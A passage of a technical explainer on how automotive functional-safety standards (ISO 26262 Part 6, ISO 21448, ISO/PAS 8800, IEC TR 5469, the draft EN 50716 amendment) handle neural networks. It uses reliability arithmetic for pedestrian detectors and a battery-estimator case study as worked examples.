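P = 1 − (1 − p)^(Kt) ≈ 1 − e^(−Ktp)

With a camera that takes 30 images a second, p would have to be below about 9 × 10⁻¹⁴ per image to stay below 10⁻⁸ per hour, which is too low to demonstrate with any test set. But the formula assumes that p is constant and that each image is a separate trial. It also counts every error as a system failure, although a car can usually cope with missing a pedestrian in a single image.

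Suppose that a person crosses the car's path once an hour and is in view for three seconds, or 90 images. The car brakes too late if the network misses the person in 15 or more images in a row. Let p be the share of images in which the network misses a person, here 1%, and let c be the probability that a miss in one image leads to another miss in the next. The expected number of dangerous gaps per hour is

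p · c¹⁴ · (1 + 75(1 − c))

The factor c¹⁴ is the probability that the first miss is followed by 14 more, and the bracket accounts for the 76 images at which a gap could begin.

| Probability of another miss (c) | Dangerous gaps per hour |
|---|---|
| 0.01 (images independent) | 7.5 × 10⁻²⁹ |
| 0.5 | 2.3 × 10⁻⁵ |
| 0.9 | 1.9 × 10⁻² |
| 1 (misses the person throughout) | 1.0 × 10⁻² |

All four networks have an error rate of 1% per image. If images were independent, the car would almost never brake too late. With c at 0.9, it would do so about once in 50 hours. Successive images show almost the same scene, so real detectors are unlikely to be near the top of the table. In Yang and Wang's simulator, for example, the detector missed 12 times in a row.

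The whole encounter is a better unit. Ladkin similarly suggests that, for software that returns to a known starting state, testers can treat the sequence of inputs up to the next reset as one input. For the detector, each crossing would count as one trial with a single result. The failure rate per hour is then the number of crossings per hour times the probability of a dangerous gap in each crossing.

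At one crossing an hour, the team would need 3 × 10⁸ crossings without a dangerous gap. On the road, that would take as long as before, but a simulated crossing takes three seconds, so 1,000 computers could run them all in about ten days. Littlewood and Strigini reported in 2011 that faster and cheaper computers had already made very extensive simulated testing feasible. Other doubts then become more important, such as whether the test environment and the program that checks the results are completely trustworthy. For example, if the simulator renders fog poorly, the team could run all 300 million crossings and still learn little about how the network performs in fog.

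### Uncertainty as a third kind of failure

A network's errors come from its design, like systematic faults, but developers can't remove them all and have to estimate how many remain, as with random hardware failures. Some German engineers therefore want a third category, uncertainty-related failures. The main standards document behind this approach is VDE-AR-E 2842-61, a German application rule for autonomous systems. VDE's *Development and trustworthiness of autonomous/cognitive systems* (2025) is the current version of its part on individual technologies.

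*Trustworthy Autonomous/Cognitive Systems*, a 2020 white paper by Putzer and Wozniak that inspired the rule, calls AI a third kind of technology beside hardware and software. In its scheme, the system's designers give the AI team requirements, each with a target level of trustworthiness. The team returns the trained component with an "uncertainty confidence indicator", a value expressing how trustworthy the component is, based on the methods and measurements the team used.

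This describes the problem better than either of the older categories, but its usefulness depends on how developers calculate the indicator. Putzer and Wozniak left the indicator's definition to later papers. Braband and Schäbe similarly criticize Putzer's 2019 proposal for not precisely defining λ_AI, a measure similar to a hazard rate.

Adler (2022), in *Das Spaltmaß für KI-Systeme*, a talk by a researcher at the Fraunhofer institute IESE, shows one way to fill the gap. An "uncertainty wrapper" is a program around the network that estimates, for each output, the probability that it is wrong. It takes three causes into account:

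- The network has limits even when its input is good.
- The input may be poor, which the wrapper can infer from a rain sensor, for example.
- The car may be outside the setting that the developers had in mind, which the wrapper can check by GPS.

In Adler's illustration, the wrapper outputs an uncertainty of 32% at a confidence level of 95%. The confidence level limits the risk that the 32% estimate is too low.

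A wrapper's error estimate rises in rain, so it handles clustered errors better than a single average does. It can't respond to conditions that no sensor measures, such as unusual clothing, and its precision is limited by the test data for each condition. By the rule of 3.0/λ, a team with 3,000 independent rainy test images and no errors can claim an error rate below 0.1% per image. That bound is useful for deciding when to slow down, but it is far above an ASIL D target.

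ISO 21448 calls such a weakness a functional insufficiency. *A Scalable Framework for Safety Assurance of Self-Driving Vehicles* (Chen, Elizebeth and colleagues, 2025) explains that ISO 26262 covers hazards from malfunctions, while ISO 21448 covers hazards that arise without a malfunction, from limits in perception, decision-making or specification. For example, a detector that misses someone in fog has a functional insufficiency.

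Whether an error falls under ISO 26262 or ISO 21448 depends on the specification. The weight of 0.98 breaks a written requirement on the wheel-speed output, so an assessor can call it a fault under ISO 26262. No written requirement determines the right answer for every image of a pedestrian, so a missed pedestrian fits ISO 21448 better. On this view, developers would have to remove every known error from the wheel-speed network, but for the pedestrian network they would have to show that the remaining risk is reasonable.

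In 2018, when ISO 21448 was still a draft, Salay and Czarnecki noted that it dealt with performance limits in the hazard analysis and in vehicle tests but contained no software development requirements comparable to those in ISO 26262 Part 6. ISO/PAS 8800 has since added guidance on AI components.

### Reliability models by operating condition

Since the error rate depends on where and when the car drives, some researchers estimate it separately for each set of conditions. If the car spends a share wᵢ of its time in condition i and fails there at a rate λᵢ, the overall rate is

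λ = Σ wᵢ · λᵢ

The averages for the clear and foggy regions were calculated this way. A carmaker that moves into a foggier market can replace the shares and keep the measured rates if fog there resembles the fog in the tests. The formula also shows where testing is most valuable. In the clear region, fog accounts for only 1% of driving but about 91% of dangerous misses.

Chen and colleagues describe a framework by Dong and colleagues that combines statistical evidence of this general kind with checks of the network's robustness. According to Chen and colleagues, its drawbacks are that it concentrates on the design stage, that engineers have to build and check each model by hand, and that it isn't clear how the result fits into the safety case for the whole car.

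In the most recent work, *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, Salako and Muhammad (2026) examine what a team may conclude from its driving records. They consider a monitor that either allows the car's planned movement or intervenes. They assess it within one "operational slice", such as dry city streets by day at 10 to 15 m/s with one software version, and count two kinds of failure there, needless interventions and missed ones.

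Conservative Bayesian inference starts from a few beliefs that the assessor can justify, such as being 90% sure that the monitor meets its target. Many probability distributions fit those beliefs. The calculation uses the one that gives the least confidence in the monitor given the test results, so the assessor doesn't have to assume details that nobody knows.

Salako and Muhammad found that an assessor who tries to use the data cautiously can still dangerously overestimate the monitor's reliability if the log records only that it failed, and not whether it braked needlessly or missed a danger. A carmaker therefore has to decide what to record before it starts collecting data.

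In Salako and Muhammad's synthetic example, the monitor makes 50,000 decisions in one slice, with two needless interventions and two missed ones. By the standard calculation, the true rate of missed interventions could be as high as 1.3 × 10⁻⁴ per decision at 95% confidence. If the monitor decided ten times a second, the sample would cover only 83 minutes of driving. The decisions would also be closely related, and they accept that treating them as independent is at best an approximation. They suggest repeating the analysis with a model in which each result depends on the one before, to see how much the conclusion changes.

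They also cite approaches that could reduce the 3 × 10⁸ hours needed before release. In one, a carmaker starts with a small deployment and expands it as safe driving accumulates, so that few people face the risk while the evidence is weak. In another, the team reuses some evidence from an earlier software version if the team can argue that the new version is an improvement. This is hard to argue for a retrained network, which may be better on average but worse for wheelchair users.

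When the monitor brakes and no collision follows, even detailed records don't show whether there would have been one without the braking. Someone has to simulate what would have happened, including how other road users would have reacted. Salako and Muhammad assume in their model that the resulting labels are correct.

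## What do newer standards and proposals put in place of the methods that fail?

A carmaker may already replace a Part 6 method that makes no sense for a neural network if it gives a rationale, but there is no agreement on what makes a replacement adequate. The Waterloo researchers tried to define this by rewriting Part 6. Standards committees have since written separate documents on AI, and ISO is now revising Part 6 itself.

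### Rewriting a row by its intent

In 2017, Salay and colleagues proposed that the standard should specify techniques by their intent and maturity instead of their details. They used the design principle "no multiple use of variable names" as an example.

Suppose a programmer uses the variable d for the difference between two wheel speeds and, twenty lines later, for the distance to the car in front. A reviewer may think that d still holds the speed difference and overlook a mistake. The principle exists to prevent this. Rewriting it takes three steps:

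1. Start from the current rule, which is that no variable name may serve two purposes.
2. Identify the intent, which is to avoid confusion so that people understand the implementation and notice bugs.
3. Write the new rule, which is that developers must use "accepted clarity increasing" techniques.

Programmers could still satisfy the new rule by giving each variable one purpose. Teams that use functional or logic programming would benefit too, because the current tables favour languages like C and Java and make other mature languages hard to accept.

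Salay and colleagues say that the old rule has no counterpart in a trained model. A neuron that responds to both legs and fence posts comes fairly close, since a reviewer who has labelled it "leg" will misunderstand part of what it does. But developers can't forbid such neurons, because training determines what each neuron responds to. Under the new rule, they could improve clarity in another way, such as by choosing a simpler type of model.

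The word "accepted" keeps a team from substituting an untested technique, but it also makes the requirement hard to meet, because in 2018 Salay and Czarnecki found no generally accepted design principles for making trained models clear. For a large network, the requirement would therefore go from not applying to applying with no known way to satisfy it. That is worse for the developers but more accurate, because the assessor would see a gap instead of an irrelevant rule.

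Rewriting the rules by intent also makes them harder to check. Salay and Czarnecki reduce the purposes of all ten unit design principles to preventing faults and making the implementation easier to interpret. An assessor can quickly check whether a program reuses a variable name, but whether it is easy enough to interpret is a matter of opinion.

A substitute can also have the right intent and still not work. Salay and Czarnecki expected measures such as neuron coverage to achieve the intent of code coverage, but in later experiments neuron coverage had little connection to the number of faults that tests revealed. A rule that states an intent should therefore require evidence that the chosen technique achieves it.

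### New requirements for data, models and training

Part 6 has no methods for several steps that determine how a network behaves. Besides a decision gate and a specification for the data set, Salay and Czarnecki added these requirements:

| Step | Requirements | What developers must do |
|---|---|---|
| Data | MLDS1–3 | Collect the data, verify it against its specification, and quantify the remaining uncertainty |
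| Choice of model | MLMS1–2 | Choose the most interpretable type that can do the job and, if possible, one that meets the partial specification by design |
| Features | MLFS1 | Show that every feature the model uses is causally related to its output |
| Training | MLTR1–2 | Assess the training procedure and build the partial specification into it |
| Validation | MLVT1–2 | Specify how to divide the data, and use validation to choose settings such as the number of layers |
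| Test results | MLTE1 | Find out why each test passed or failed |

MLMS2 is useful when a partial specification suits a known type of model. For example, a convolutional network applies the same weights at every position in an image, which helps it recognise a pedestrian anywhere in it. Choosing a suitable model leaves developers with less to prove after training.

MLFS1 is meant to exclude misleading correlations. If most of the training photographs with pedestrians were taken during the day, the average brightness of an image will help predict whether it shows a pedestrian. Salay and Czarnecki would not accept average brightness as a feature, however strong the correlation. The requirement is easier to meet when people choose the model's features. A deep network forms its own features from the pixels, so developers first have to find out what those features are.

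MLTR1 covers four possible weaknesses in training: differences between the training environment and the road, gradual changes in the surroundings, overfitting, and an error measure that ignores safety. As an invented example of the last weakness, suppose network A misses 2 pedestrians and raises 30 false alarms, while network B misses 10 pedestrians and raises 10 false alarms. If every error counts as 1, B looks better, with 20 errors against 32. If a missed pedestrian counts as 10 and a false alarm still counts as 1, A's total is 50 and B's is 110, so training would favour A.

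Salay and Czarnecki deal with uncertainty in the data by separating "known unknowns" from "unknown unknowns". A known unknown is an example that nobody has collected but that resembles existing data closely enough for a program to work out its label. Adding artificial snow to a labelled photograph produces one. Anything else missing from the data is an unknown unknown. They mention a proposal to find some of these cases by running two different autopilots in the same car and recording the scenes in which the autopilots disagree.

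They also turned their requirements into a list of questions for a team to work through when its network fails a test, instead of correcting a faulty line of code. Could a programmed component do this job? Is there a rule about correct outputs that the team has not used yet? What kind of data is missing? Would a different model or training procedure help?

The new requirements have no method tables. Teams at ASIL A and ASIL D must both analyse their training procedures, but an assessor has no guidance on how much more thorough the ASIL D analysis should be.

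### How ISO/PAS 8800 divides the work

ISO/PAS 8800, *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (2024), covers much of the same material. A PAS, or Publicly Available Specification, is a document that ISO can publish faster than a full standard. Burton, who co-wrote the study of the dry-road classifier, chairs the working group responsible for ISO/PAS 8800.

The document adapts clauses of ISO 26262 to address malfunctions of an AI system and extends ideas from ISO 21448 to address functional insufficiencies. It also covers some functions outside the scope of ISO 21448, such as an engine controller that uses AI to improve performance.

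Skoglund and colleagues describe how the document divides a vehicle function. The table applies their description to automatic braking for pedestrians.

| Part of the function | Example | Which document applies |
|---|---|---|
| The whole vehicle function | Braking for pedestrians | ISO 26262 |
| Elements outside the AI system | Brake control software | ISO 26262 |
| Conventional components inside the AI system | Code that resizes the camera image | ISO 26262 |
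| The AI system as a whole | The pedestrian detector with its supporting code | ISO/PAS 8800 |
| The AI model | The trained network and its weights | ISO/PAS 8800 |

ISO 21448 also applies to a function that depends on a camera. The division removes the learned weights from the direct scope of the Part 6 tables, which suit them poorly, but keeps the resizing code within it. The inference code is harder to classify because it is a conventional program whose only purpose is to run the model. Annex F, on identifying software units in systems based on neural networks, may settle where it belongs.

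Clause 6.1, about a page long, covers the application of ISO 26262 to the development of AI systems. Annex C is a seven-page gap analysis of ISO 26262 for machine learning and could be the official counterpart to the Waterloo reviews. It is informative, so it contains no binding requirements. ISO sells the full document, and the free preview gives only the titles of clause 6.1 and both annexes, so ISO's verdicts on individual Part 6 methods are not freely available.

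The public introduction states that ISO 26262 alone is sufficient for some AI technology but does not specify which. The wheel-speed network would be a natural candidate, because four tests can prove it correct for every pair of readings.

For other uses of AI, ISO says that it cannot give detailed requirements for reaching an acceptably low risk, because the applications vary too much and the technology changes too fast. ISO/PAS 8800 instead concentrates on principles for building an assurance argument for each project. Its biggest departure from Part 6 is that the team has to explain why the methods it chose are sufficient, rather than starting from a list of named methods with a recommendation level for each ASIL. This approach can accommodate new techniques, but it gives an assessor less to compare the team's work with.

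The longest of the main clauses, at about 16 pages, deals with data, which Part 6 hardly covers. It covers a data set's safety analysis, requirements, design, implementation, verification, validation and maintenance, much as Part 6 does for a program. Another clause deals with the period after sale, including how to retrain a network, validate it again and approve the new version. Salay and Czarnecki's requirements do little to address this.

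The process also allows requirements to change more readily. If the AI system can't meet a safety requirement, the team goes back to the engineers responsible for the vehicle. They might restrict the function to daylight, add a radar or divide the requirement differently between components. This is a sensible response to a network that nobody can fully repair, but an assessor should check that each change reduces the risk and doesn't just make the requirement easier to meet.

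### The battery estimator as a test case

Skoglund and colleagues at the Swedish research institute RISE tried this division on the neural network that estimates a battery's state of charge. They placed a simple monitor without AI alongside the network. The monitor uses voltage and temperature and can block the network's estimate to prevent thermal runaway, in which a battery heats itself faster and faster. ISO 26262 applies to the monitor and ISO/PAS 8800 to the network.

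They treated the estimator as a sensor to decide what the monitor and the network each had to do. Part 5 of ISO 26262 lists typical sensor failures, including values that are out of range, constantly too high or low, stuck, or oscillating. They assigned each countermeasure in the standard to the monitor or the network. The monitor received conventional tasks, such as comparing redundant inputs and rejecting implausible values, which engineers can test with established methods.

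Three concerns remained for the network:

- It needs online monitoring that notices when its behaviour deviates during normal operation.
- Its outputs on known test patterns must match the expected ones.
- It must respond safely to sensor values outside the valid range.

The experiments addressed the second concern. The network receives each measurement as a 64-bit number, scaled to between 0 and 1. Skoglund and colleagues fixed one bit at a time at 0 or 1. They did this for 62 of the 64 bits in each of the three inputs, which makes 372 different faults.

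The effect of a fault could depend on the battery's charge. Fixing bit 11 of the voltage at 1 made no difference until the charge fell below about 44%, because that bit is already 1 for values from 0.5 up to 1. Below 0.5 the bit is 0, and changing it to 1 turns a value such as 0.4 into 1.6, which a range check would reject because no correct value exceeds 1. Fixing bit 10 at 0 is more dangerous because it turns 0.6 into 0.0375, which is badly wrong but still within the range. To detect that error, a monitor would have to compare the voltage with some other measurement.

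These experiments give little evidence that the estimator is safe. They show that it needs protection from corrupted inputs, but Skoglund and colleagues left testing the monitor for future work. Since the monitor also relies on the voltage, a faulty voltage sensor could cause errors in both the estimator and the monitor at once. The training data also came from only six discharge cycles, whereas overcharging happens while a battery is charging. Skoglund and colleagues believe the results are illustrative for charging as well, but they did not test this.

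The division itself is more useful because it gives an assessor a component that conventional methods can verify and a short list of questions about the network. It works best if the monitor can catch every dangerous failure. If it can't, as Skoglund and colleagues point out, the network keeps some of the safety requirements, and the team needs convincing evidence for the network too.

### Interviews on how companies use ISO/PAS 8800

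The best evidence on how companies use the document is a master's thesis from Chalmers University of Technology, *Safe AI Compliance in CI/CD for Software-Defined Vehicles* (Daneshvar-Minabi and Heijkenskjöld, 2026). It draws on interviews with twelve specialists about current practice and six more about possible improvements. Most worked in Sweden or Germany, and many were safety engineers. The first twelve had an average of 21 years' experience in industry.

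Some interviewees knew ISO/PAS 8800, but their companies largely lacked a formal process for following it. Interviewees most often had a general familiarity with the subject but no practical experience, so the interviewers gave a short presentation on it.

Formal conformity would take a lot of work. According to Daneshvar-Minabi and Heijkenskjöld, the document contains 49 mandatory requirements, and each of its nine technical clauses ends by listing documents that the team should produce. No law requires conformity, and ISO may change the requirements in a later version, so companies that conform now might have to redo some of the work. One interviewee called the situation a "chicken and egg" problem because the committee needs experience from industry to improve the document, but companies are waiting for it to mature before they use it.

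Eighteen interviews can't show what share of carmakers follow ISO/PAS 8800, and companies can use parts of it without claiming conformity.

### The general standard IEC 61508 and its AI supplements

IEC 61508, the parent standard of ISO 26262, has its own tables of software methods, so experts on industrial machinery and other equipment also have to decide whether such methods apply to neural networks. In January 2024, ISO and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) published a technical report on this subject, ISO/IEC TR 5469, *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems*. Annex A examines whether the techniques in the software part of IEC 61508 apply to the elements of an AI system.

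In ISO/IEC's 2023 draft, this analysis took up 13 pages, almost twice the length of the gap analysis in ISO/PAS 8800. The free sample of the draft stops before the annex, so its assessments of particular techniques are in the paid text, as are those in ISO/PAS 8800. A carmaker with the full text still could not copy the assessments directly, because the two standards have different tables and different safety levels.

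The reasoning behind the report, according to the draft's introduction, is that when scientists understand how the inputs determine the output, a model can be transparent and complete enough for engineers to show that it meets functional safety requirements. This is hard to show when no scientific model exists. The wheel-speed comparison clearly belongs to the first case and pedestrian detection to the second, while battery estimation lies in between.

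The report sorts AI technology into classes on a similar basis. Where engineers can't directly show compliance with existing standards, it divides the creation and use of an AI system into three stages and derives acceptance criteria for them. ISO/PAS 8800 adapts this framework to cars but does not use the classes explicitly.

TR 5469 only gives information, but its successor, TS 22440, will set requirements in the first of its three parts. ISO and IEC registered that part as a project in May 2024 (ISO/IEC, *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems — Part 1*). DIN's *Artificial intelligence*, the German standards body's page on the project, says that engineers should use Part 1 together with existing functional safety standards, so they will still need IEC 61508 or ISO 26262. Part 2 will give guidance, according to BSI's *New Work Item Proposal*. Part 3 will contain examples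 of application, which might help developers more than further general principles would. The comment period for a committee draft of Part 3 closed on 11 April 2026 (ISO/IEC, *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems — Part 3*).

### A draft amendment for railway software

The railway software committee has been more cautious. Its standard, EN 50716, already lists AI and machine learning in a table of techniques for software architecture. In April 2026, the European standards body CENELEC circulated a draft amendment on AI, which iTeh Standards' *Railway Applications* reproduces in part. National committees had until 26 June to respond, and publication is planned for 25 April 2027.

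The draft adds explanations but no new technical requirements. The committee considers standards for AI too immature to justify less restrictive provisions. Much of the new text is about AI tools that help people write or test software. It covers, for example, the need to record which version of a cloud-based tool they used.

The draft is clearer than the public parts of ISO/PAS 8800 about networks that perform a safety function. It treats building an untrained model and writing the training algorithm as ordinary software engineering. If the function has a safety integrity level, developers must apply the relevant requirements of EN 50716 to both. Developers keep the existing techniques but need additional ones for the training process and the trained software.

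The committee lists four problems that it is not confident anyone can solve, even with techniques now under development:

- collecting sufficiently complete and accurate training data
- verifying the trained software
- confirming that the software has learned the right function
- dealing with adversarial attacks and missing causality

The draft overstates the second problem when it says that nobody can analyse the structure of trained software, and that static analysis therefore cannot supplement testing. Network verifiers do a form of static analysis on the weights, and they have proved properties of networks with millions of weights. There is still good reason to call the problem unsolved, because those proofs leave most of a camera network's behaviour unchecked.

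### The third edition of ISO 26262

ISO could change the Part 6 tables themselves in the third edition. DIN's German project page, *Road vehicles*, lists the new Part 6 as a working draft, an early stage in ISO's process, with work starting on 21 October 2024. Comment periods closed on 3 March 2026 for the second working drafts of the vocabulary, ISO's *Road vehicles — Functional safety — Part 1*, and of Part 9, which covers safety analyses and ASIL decomposition. The parts therefore seem to be advancing together, but these dates don't show how far Part 6 has progressed.

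ISO and the national bodies do not say on their project pages what the new Part 6 will require for machine learning. The most specific public account is *What to Expect with Version 3 of ISO 26262* (2024) by UL Solutions, a company that sells safety services. It says that the new edition will tailor the application of Part 6 to machine learning and extend Annex C to cover it. UL Solutions published this account more than nine months before the start date on DIN's page, so the plans may have changed. The company did not expect the new edition before 2027, and even that looks optimistic, because a working draft still has to pass through a committee draft, a formal enquiry and final approval.

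Annex C of the current Part 6 covers calibration data, so extending it to machine learning could mean treating learned weights as calibration data. This would help companies control which weights go into which car, but it would not help them find badly trained weights.

The promise to "tailor" Part 6 could mean anything from rewriting every table row according to its intent to adding a reference to ISO/PAS 8800. Until ISO publishes the new edition, a team developing a neural network has to work with the tables in *Road vehicles — Functional safety — Part 6* (2018) and justify its own substitutes for the methods that fail.
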